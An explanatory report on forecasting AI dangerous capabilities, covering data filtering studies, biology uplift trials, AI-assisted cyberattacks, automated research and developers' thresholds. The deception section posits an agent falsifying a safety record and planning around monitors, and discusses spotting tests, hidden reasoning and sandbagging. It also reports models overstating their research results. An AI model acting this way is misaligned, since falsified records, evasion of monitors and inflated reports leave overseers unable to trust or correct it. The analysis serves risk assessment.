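A four-axis model from September 2026 extends the Epoch index while still letting the data determine the abilities. Its developers had noticed that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse. No single scale can put both groups in the right order on both tests. They therefore included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and gave every test-taker four abilities. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

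| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Forecast for the best AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027 and past the top human performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath | Already past every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
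| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | None, because nobody had run the leading models on these tests |

The forecasts extend each axis's recent rate of improvement, measured over a year and a half. They are less certain than their specific dates imply, because the scores fill only 6 percent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities can explain so few scores equally well, and the developers got different axes when they ran the calculation several times. *SkillEval* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of statistical models with several abilities.

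The developers got consistent axes only by adding assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. They also favored results in which each new AI model in a series, such as Claude Opus, was better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best AI models were still below the average human on fluid intelligence, while in the other six they had reached the level of a skilled generalist.

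The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. But some of that advantage probably comes from including human groups, whose strengths are very different from those of AI models. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI models differ from one another in four ways.

Most importantly for this question, reasoning and knowledge fell on the same axis. WMDP largely tests recall and FrontierMath tests extremely hard mathematical reasoning, yet both help define the "scientific knowledge and reasoning" axis. The developers say that the models' lead over people on this axis has more to do with breadth of recall than with doing science. A model could rise on the axis by learning more facts, reasoning better, or both, and its score would not show which of these had happened. The fluid-intelligence axis is closer to pure reasoning, but it is based on puzzles, several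 of them visual, and may be a poor guide to reasoning in chemistry.

Scientific knowledge and scientific reasoning may still be separate abilities. They may have merged in the calculation because the same leading models are best at both, or because GPQA requires both and so links the other tests. More scores from models like Inkling and Inkling-Small, on tests of both pure recall and reasoning, would make the two easier to separate.

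### Can one ability make up for another?

Counting abilities leaves open how they combine. Let θr be a model's reasoning and θk its knowledge, and let b be the difficulty of a task. The four-axis model is compensatory, which means that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With two equally important abilities, its formula is:

chance of success = σ(θr + θk − b)

A conjunctive task needs both abilities at once, so each has its own threshold, br for reasoning and bk for knowledge, and the two chances multiply:

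chance of success = σ(θr − br) × σ(θk − bk)

*Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which requires skill with both fractions and equations. Similarly, to factor the year the Hackergame began, a model must both know the right year and do arithmetic reliably.

Set all the thresholds to zero and compare a lopsided model, with reasoning of 3 and knowledge of −1, with a balanced one that has 1 of each:

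| | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided (3, −1) | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26 |
| Balanced (1, 1) | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 |

The first formula gives the two models the same result. Under the second, the balanced model is twice as likely to succeed, and no improvement in reasoning alone could raise the lopsided model's chance of success above 0.27. A forecast of danger therefore depends heavily on which formula fits real tasks.

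The developers of the four-axis model tried a conjunctive version, but the fit never converged on an answer. This isn't evidence that real tasks are compensatory, because the table of scores was 94 percent empty. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) explains that conjunctive models need much more data than compensatory ones and give less precise estimates. It also cites simulations in which the compensatory and conjunctive formulas gave nearly the same results when the skills were strongly correlated. The formulas differ noticeably only for test-takers who are much stronger in one skill than another, and few AI models are that uneven.

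Whole-benchmark scores make the difference even harder to see. If half the questions in a benchmark need only facts and half need only reasoning, a model can make up for poor recall by getting more of the reasoning questions right. Its total score then looks compensatory, even though no single question allows one ability to make up for the other.

Answers to individual questions are more informative. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used answers from 11 AI models to 1,040 planning questions, with several ways of prompting. A conjunctive formula with two abilities, in which a model needs both to do well on a question, predicted 86.1 percent of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7 percent for a formula with one ability. It also did best on two standard measures that penalise complexity. A compensatory formula with two abilities,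 in which strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, predicted answers hardly better than the one-ability formula.

But that last comparison was unfair, because the compensatory formula that Huang and colleagues used weights both abilities equally on every question, which reduces them to a single number, their sum. A fairer comparison would use a compensatory formula whose weights differ between questions, as the four-axis model's weights differ between benchmarks. Also, neither of the two abilities they found was factual knowledge. The study does show that a conjunctive formula can be fitted to AI models' answers when there are enough of them.

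If a task is conjunctive but the analysis assumes it is compensatory, the errors in ability estimates are small on average but larger for test-takers with one strong skill and one weak skill. Tamano and colleagues explain that these test-takers get estimates that are too low, especially for the strong skill, because failures caused by the weak skill are partly attributed to the strong one. An index that makes the compensatory assumption could therefore underestimate the reasoning of a small model like VibeThinker-3B, whose failures may come from missing facts.

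## How much danger remains when dangerous knowledge is left out of training?

A model that reasons well but lacks the relevant knowledge should fail at a dangerous task that requires both. Data filtering, or removing chosen material from the training data, comes closest to testing this prediction. Researchers train two models the same way, except that they leave documents on a particular subject out of one model's training data. They check that the filtered model's general ability matches the other's, then measure what it can still do in that subject.

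Filtering virology papers out of a model's training data removes procedural knowledge as well as facts about viruses, because the papers also describe laboratory methods.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a final part that included more science. The filtered model saw some of the remaining text twice so that it trained on the same amount as the unfiltered model.

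The list of terms was deliberately broad and included "bioinformatics". In a set of labelled documents, it caught 98 percent of those on the target topics, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on those topics. The filtered model was therefore trained without a good deal of harmless biology as well.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. Always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of these questions right, so the researchers left out 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model was never shown the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

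| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Dangerous biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When it could see them, it beat guessing by 10 points, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Knowledge of general biology may have helped it rule out some options, and it may still have used test-taking tricks that the researchers missed.

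General ability hardly changed. A weaker filter, which used a second check to put harmless documents back into the final part of pretraining, gave a general average of 57.9 percent, higher than with no filter. But differences of a point or two between single training runs probably mean little.

However, none of the four general tests requires much reasoning. They cover school and college subjects, everyday physical common sense, reading, and choosing a plausible continuation of a story. The models also had no reasoning training, and even the unfiltered one had learned fairly little dangerous biology. The experiment is good evidence that filtering prevents recall, but it can't show what a model with strong reasoning could do without the filtered knowledge.

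O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied by someone else. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the models could read the abstract containing the answer, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This agrees with the SynthWorlds results, in which models reasoned about people and places that were not in their training data. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they tested reading more than the ability to plan or solve problems with the information.

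One reply, from O'Brien and colleagues, is that a model with a search tool adds little to what its user could do with the search tool alone, because a user who can give the model the right document could also read it. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact from a clearly written paper, but less so when the user cannot understand the paper, doesn't know which paper to look for, or would have to combine details from a hundred of them.

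Developers could also use this finding to control access to dangerous knowledge. They could train a model without that knowledge, keep the knowledge in a separate database, and let the model search the database only when working for users they have vetted. The database would resemble the external memory that Han and colleagues proposed for a different purpose.

### The gap grows with size

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

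compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

A slowdown of 10 means a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the largest model, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30, while removing only the medical tokens within each document gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 and did less damage to the model's knowledge of other biology. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

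The 7,000 figure is less certain than the direction of the trend. The largest model used less than 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so the comparison presumably extends the trend to models smaller than any in the study. Other tests confirm that the loss of medical ability was severe. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, and one of their answers to a health question described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores in sciences unrelated to medicine did not noticeably fall.

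*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests a reason. A small model gets better at predicting papers on a removed subject, such as nuclear physics, mostly by learning how language works, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement has to come from text about the subject, which a filtered model never sees.

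Filtered models can become more dangerous even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. If a task becomes possible at a certain level of ability, filtering delays the date at which models reach that level. To estimate that date, a forecaster needs to know how fast the filtered models are improving, not how far behind they are.

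The trend also appears in models that don't use language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a language model learns by predicting words. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements.

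From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For all other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. The filtered models therefore gained 36 percent as much from size as the unfiltered models did on viral proteins, and 99 percent as much on the rest.

The loss was very uneven. In the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had made predictions worse for only one family of viruses, the retroviruses. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus proteins best, and filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. An average over a whole subject can hide parts of it that hardly changed.

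All of these results describe models as their developers left them, but anyone who has the missing material can later train an open-weight model on it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the model learn the unwanted subject, but in parameters that they could delete afterwards. They set aside a small part of every layer for that subject and treated each piece of training text in one of three ways:

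- If the text was clearly about the subject, it could change only the parameters set aside.
- If the text was clearly about something else, the model had to predict it with those parameters switched off.
- If the label was uncertain, the model trained on the text in the ordinary way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates labelling errors because learning seems to reinforce itself. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters.

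Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than one trained on filtered text. Reaching the same general ability took about 6 percent more compute.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects, giving virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each. When half the training text had no labels, a model trained on filtered text did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. With removable modules, the figure fell to 60 percent, which is better, but a model at that stage has still learned a lot, much of it from general text.

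These experiments show that a network can learn a subject without spreading it through all its parameters. They do not separate reasoning from factual knowledge, because each removable part holds its subject's methods as well as its facts. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate two abilities cleanly if they overlap too much.

### Hacking and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight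 hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from both the reinforcement learning tasks and mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected text.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had dangerous knowledge left out of its training, scored 81.0 percent on its developer's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained with that knowledge scored 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express.

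The removals therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth. This drop understates their effect, because points are harder to gain near the top of a test, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the filtered model kept most of its hacking ability.

Doing better than Kimi K3 may not have been difficult. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes government tests in which Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The new model could have overtaken it just by being better at general programming.

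Filtering the training data will probably reduce a model's hacking ability less than its recall of biology. Finding a flaw in a program means reading the code, working out what it does with unexpected input, and checking. A programmer who notices that a form has room for 64 characters might test what happens when someone types 65, whether the aim is to repair the program or to break into it. Even a developer who deletes every article about hacking can't remove this skill without making the model a worse programmer.

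O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contains it. The result of a particular experiment on a virus may appear in a handful of papers, while lessons about how programs go wrong appear wherever people write and correct code.

But the results for biology and hacking are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a small model could recall facts, while Moonshot tested whether a model more than 400 times larger could carry out a task. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered all the training text. Moonshot seems to have filtered only the later stages, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still have been trained on plenty of text about hacking in the main part of pretraining. Unlike the smaller model, it also had reinforcement learning.

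The contrast could therefore come from the kind of test as much as from the subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have lost many facts about hacking that it didn't need for Moonshot's test. A large model trained without dangerous biology might fail to recall the facts but still plan experiments well. A fairer comparison would filter both subjects from the same strong model's training data, then test recall and practical tasks in each. Roland and colleagues removed both subjects from the same models, but they measured only how well the models predicted text.

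### Could a strong reasoner work out what is missing?

Much of what people write about a subject, unlike a founding year, can be inferred from other information, so a filter that removes an explicit statement may leave behind clues to what it said.

Models can learn a surprising amount from traces of a subject in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which contained short French phrases. This is one reason they preferred to filter individual tokens. Filtering whole documents would either miss such phrases or discard a lot of harmless English.

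Treutlein and colleagues, whose work Rathi and Radford cite, tested directly whether a model can piece together scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), they further trained a language model only on distances between known cities and one city that the training documents never named. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any steps. Similarly, a model trained on the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased.

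The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. The Paris example is also easier than recovering dangerous knowledge would be, because the model had already learned where Paris is and only had to recognise which city fitted the hints. A model trained on filtered text would have to reconstruct something it had never learned.

Results from the protein models suggest that such reconstruction is limited, at least without reasoning. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models' performance on other families hardly changed. The models had apparently learned each family mainly from its own proteins, so training on one family helped little with another.

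Some general knowledge did carry over. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which was still 0.091 ahead afterward.

Protein models cannot write a chain of thought, and of the language models in the filtering experiments, only Kimi K3.1 Pro had reasoning training. It is therefore still unclear how much of the missing knowledge a strong reasoner could reconstruct. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size might reverse in very capable models, which could learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed or a few examples found with a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score is consistent with this, but its general coding skill is a simpler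 explanation.

The remaining danger probably depends largely on how easily a model can test its guesses. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices with two options each, and every document giving the right options is missing from the training text. The options can be combined in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways. If the model can settle six of the choices by reasoning, it has only 16 combinations left to test.

Narrowing 1,024 combinations to 16 makes little difference on a computer that tries one a second, because trying all 1,024 takes only 17 minutes. In a laboratory where each attempt takes a week, 1,024 attempts would take almost 20 years, and 16 would take less than four months. Reasoning could therefore replace a great deal of missing knowledge in biology, but only if the model is right about all six choices. If it gets one wrong, none of the remaining 16 combinations will work, and the failures won't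 necessarily show which choice was wrong. In hacking, quick feedback makes both missing knowledge and faulty reasoning easier to overcome.

Rathi and Radford think filtering would be useful even if a strong reasoner could fill some of the gaps. The model would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject in its chain of thought, which would give a monitoring program much more text to examine than a short question and answer. This advantage would shrink if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, which OpenAI found that models with better pretraining can do. The advantage also depends on the developer running the model, because nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer.

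## Which dangers depend on reasoning and which on knowledge?

Leaving knowledge out of training works best against dangers that depend on facts a model can neither work out nor look up. How much protection it gives therefore depends on the danger. The four below need different mixtures of facts, reasoning and hands-on skill:

| Danger | Facts | Reasoning | Hands-on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specialised science, much of it published | Planning experiments and working out why they failed | A great deal, in a laboratory |
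| Cyberattacks | Known flaws and how common software behaves | Following what a program does with unexpected input | Operating computers, which a model can do itself |
| Automated AI research | Existing methods and results | Choosing promising ideas, designing tests, interpreting noisy results | Running code and experiments, also on computers |
| Deception by a model | Its own situation, including who checks its work | Planning ahead and keeping a false account consistent | Almost none |

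### Weapons: better recall than the experts

The best AI models score far higher than specialists on tests of dangerous scientific knowledge. In the scores collected for the four-axis model, the best model got 80.9 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions, while people with doctorates in the field got 43.3 percent. In biology, the scores were 87.5 and 60.5 percent. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that several already matched or beat experts on the biology questions.

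These scores are a poor measure of danger. WMDP covers many fields, but a specialist with a doctorate has studied only a small part of one and can usually look up a missing fact. A test-taker can also guess the answers to many of the biology questions from the options alone.

Harder tests have solved the problem only briefly. According to Epoch AI, models have rapidly reached the top of all the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks.

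Models do less well when they have to apply what they know. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on which specialised software suits a given job, such as designing a protein. Many scored at or near 80 percent. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed. Some models refused more of those questions, but refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

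### Two trials with very different results

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Two trials published in February 2026 measured it directly by giving 2025 models to some people and not to others.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47 novices, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks in just one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

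The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but this is a ratio of odds:

odds = chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer

A 5 percent chance of being right equals odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a chance of about 18 percent. This agrees with the reported rise in accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this question in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models with the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks modelled on producing a virus. The staff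 who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only: all tasks | about 5% | over 17% |
| Computer only: questions about failed virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people without AI and four with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The result is also hard to reconcile with the models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

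However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people succeeded. It had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

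Both trials suggest that novices use AI badly. On one molecular biology test in the computer-only trial, AI alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. A novice may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, newer models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent on the questions about failed virology experiments, about twice the novices' score.

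One result in the computer-only trial suggests that AI helped mainly by supplying knowledge. On a set of virology design tasks, novices scored 58.2 percent without AI and 53.4 percent with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for these tasks, and they suspect this removed AI's usual advantage in finding information. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the evidence is weak.

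### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

A natural explanation for the laboratory result is that AI can supply facts but not manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a task whose first step was choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

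In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this choice requested the right materials, but many people had requested several materials, some of them wrong. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 people who finished the task were among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent (12 of 56) from the original count. The laboratory work would then be less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

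The AI models often gave wrong advice about the choice. The organisers had supplied the data participants needed to make it, so these mistakes look more like poor reasoning, or a poor grasp of the method, than a lack of facts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choice, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better reasoning could increase uplift considerably without improving anyone's manual skills.

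Some hands-on skills are also easier to learn than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that although the judgement to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years to develop, novices can learn routine techniques within weeks. The trial gives this some support. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Robots may also take over some of the work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory.

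Building a weapon would still take many more steps than the trial included. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if seven steps each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is below 1 percent. Help with one or two steps would change this very little, but if AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 8.2 percent.

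All of these results concern novices. An expert can supply facts that a model lacks, notice its mistakes and do the laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an unreleased model that was good at high-level reasoning but had blind spots on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio concluded that the model's ability to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Filtering facts out of a model would therefore do less to stop a trained biologist than a novice.

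The trials provide no direct evidence about chemical weapons. High scores on WMDP's chemistry questions show that models know the subject, but the biology trials are a good reason not to treat such scores as a measure of uplift.

### Cyberattacks: old methods at greater speed

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models, or bought illicitly resold access to other models.

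On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many would have happened without it.

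If ordinary precautions would stop most of these attacks, the attackers are mainly exploiting weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. This depends less on invention than on procedural knowledge and the persistence to try the same methods on thousands of targets, which explains why cheap models are good enough. A forecaster who expected danger only once models could discover new kinds of attack would have missed the rise in attacks.

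The agencies may have missed some more inventive attacks, since a new method is harder to detect than a familiar one. Finding an unknown flaw takes much more reasoning than exploiting a known one, and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering removes little reasoning ability.

Breaking encryption depends even more on reasoning, because an attacker may need a new mathematical result. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the attack, which would need a quantum computer to run. The American standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Training data can't contain an attack of this kind before somebody finds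 it, so filtering the data could remove only the mathematics that leads to it.

### AI research: knowing a method and inventing one

Automated AI research would be dangerous mainly because it could speed up the development of other dangerous abilities. If AI models could improve their successors without much human help, those abilities might appear faster than developers could test for them.

Much of AI research is engineering, which models already do well. The researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and later experiments have supported them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all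 the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, and measured how much of the human improvement they achieved:

share of gain = improvement from the model's method ÷ improvement from the human method

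GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement in score, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Neither model had seen the human method, and both had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. Their write-ups also overstated their results, which would make it harder for a human supervisor to tell a good idea from a bad one.

Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task either. They already knew of the human method, and recalling a good idea is much easier than coming up with it, so their higher scores are not good evidence that models had become more inventive. But the newer models may also have been better researchers, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Epoch AI could separate them by describing the method to the older models, or by testing the newer ones on a method that appeared after their training.

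The newer models did not fully solve the task, which also shows that knowing about a method is not enough. A model still has to work out details, find its own mistakes and choose which experiments to run. But a published idea can enter the next model's training data within months, and that model may then score higher on an old research problem without being any better at inventing.

The study may understate what AI could contribute, because it compared the models with a method that had already succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try fail, and a typical human with the same budget might also have achieved only a small share of the gain. A laboratory could run thousands of agents and keep the one good result, though this would be expensive where every test requires training a large model.

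AI could speed up research even without inventing much. Suppose engineering takes 80 percent of a team's time and choosing and interpreting experiments takes the other 20 percent. If AI made the engineering instantaneous, the team would work five times as fast. It could go faster only if AI also took over some of the experimental work. Fully automating research would therefore require better research judgement as well as engineering skill.

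### Deception: knowledge of the model's own situation

An AI model deceives people when it leads them to believe something false in order to achieve some result, such as passing a test or avoiding correction. Unlike an ordinary mistake, deception requires the model to represent both what is true and the false belief it is trying to create.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut the cost of running a factory, and the agent finds it can do so by skipping a safety check and entering a false result. To avoid being caught, it would need to know who reads the records, whether a sensor keeps a separate copy, and whether a second model monitors its chain of thought. It would then have to plan around all of these and give consistent answers if someone asked about the check later. The agent would therefore need both knowledge and reasoning, and would fail if it planned brilliantly but did not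 know about the sensor, or if it knew about the sensor but could not keep its account consistent.

Researchers call knowledge of this kind situational awareness. It includes what the model is, how its developer trains and tests it, and whether it is currently in a test or in real use. A model learns some of this from ordinary text, since people have written a lot about how developers train and monitor language models. But its pretraining data can't contain much about the model itself, which didn't exist when people wrote that text. The model has to get those details from later training or instructions from the developer, or infer them.

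Filtering training data is a weaker safeguard against deception than against biological weapons, because a model can spot signs that it is being tested without knowing specialised facts. If every company in a scenario has a made-up name, the files contain only what the task requires, and an unlocked door leads straight to a valuable secret, the scenario is probably a test. A model that reasons well might work this out even if its developer had removed every document about AI testing.

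Better reasoning can also make deception harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the leading models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they do more reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought.

This danger makes the other three harder to measure. A model that recognised a test of its ability to help with weapons could deliberately answer badly, and a forecaster might then wrongly attribute its low score to missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

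### What developers' thresholds measure

The leading developers have set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds mostly describe whole tasks, and a model would not cross any of them through recall alone.

For biological and chemical weapons, the threshold in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) has a similar threshold for helping novices to create known threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) is based on how much additional harm people with low to medium resources could do. All three depend on what a person and a model can achieve together.

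The thresholds for AI research also describe whole jobs, but they require different levels of ability. OpenAI's lower threshold requires a model to be as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career engineer. One of Google DeepMind's requires a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's requires a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that was excellent at engineering but poor at inventing methods might cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

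OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks includes automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The attacks Britain's cyber agency described could do a great deal of damage without reaching that threshold, because so many targets are poorly defended.

The companies differ most over deception. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to measuring separate abilities, since it depends on whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage also depends on how much people rely on a model and what it has access to, so an existing model could cross the threshold if it were given more responsibility. OpenAI has no fixed threshold for abilities such as deliberately underperforming on tests, and treats them as subjects for further research.

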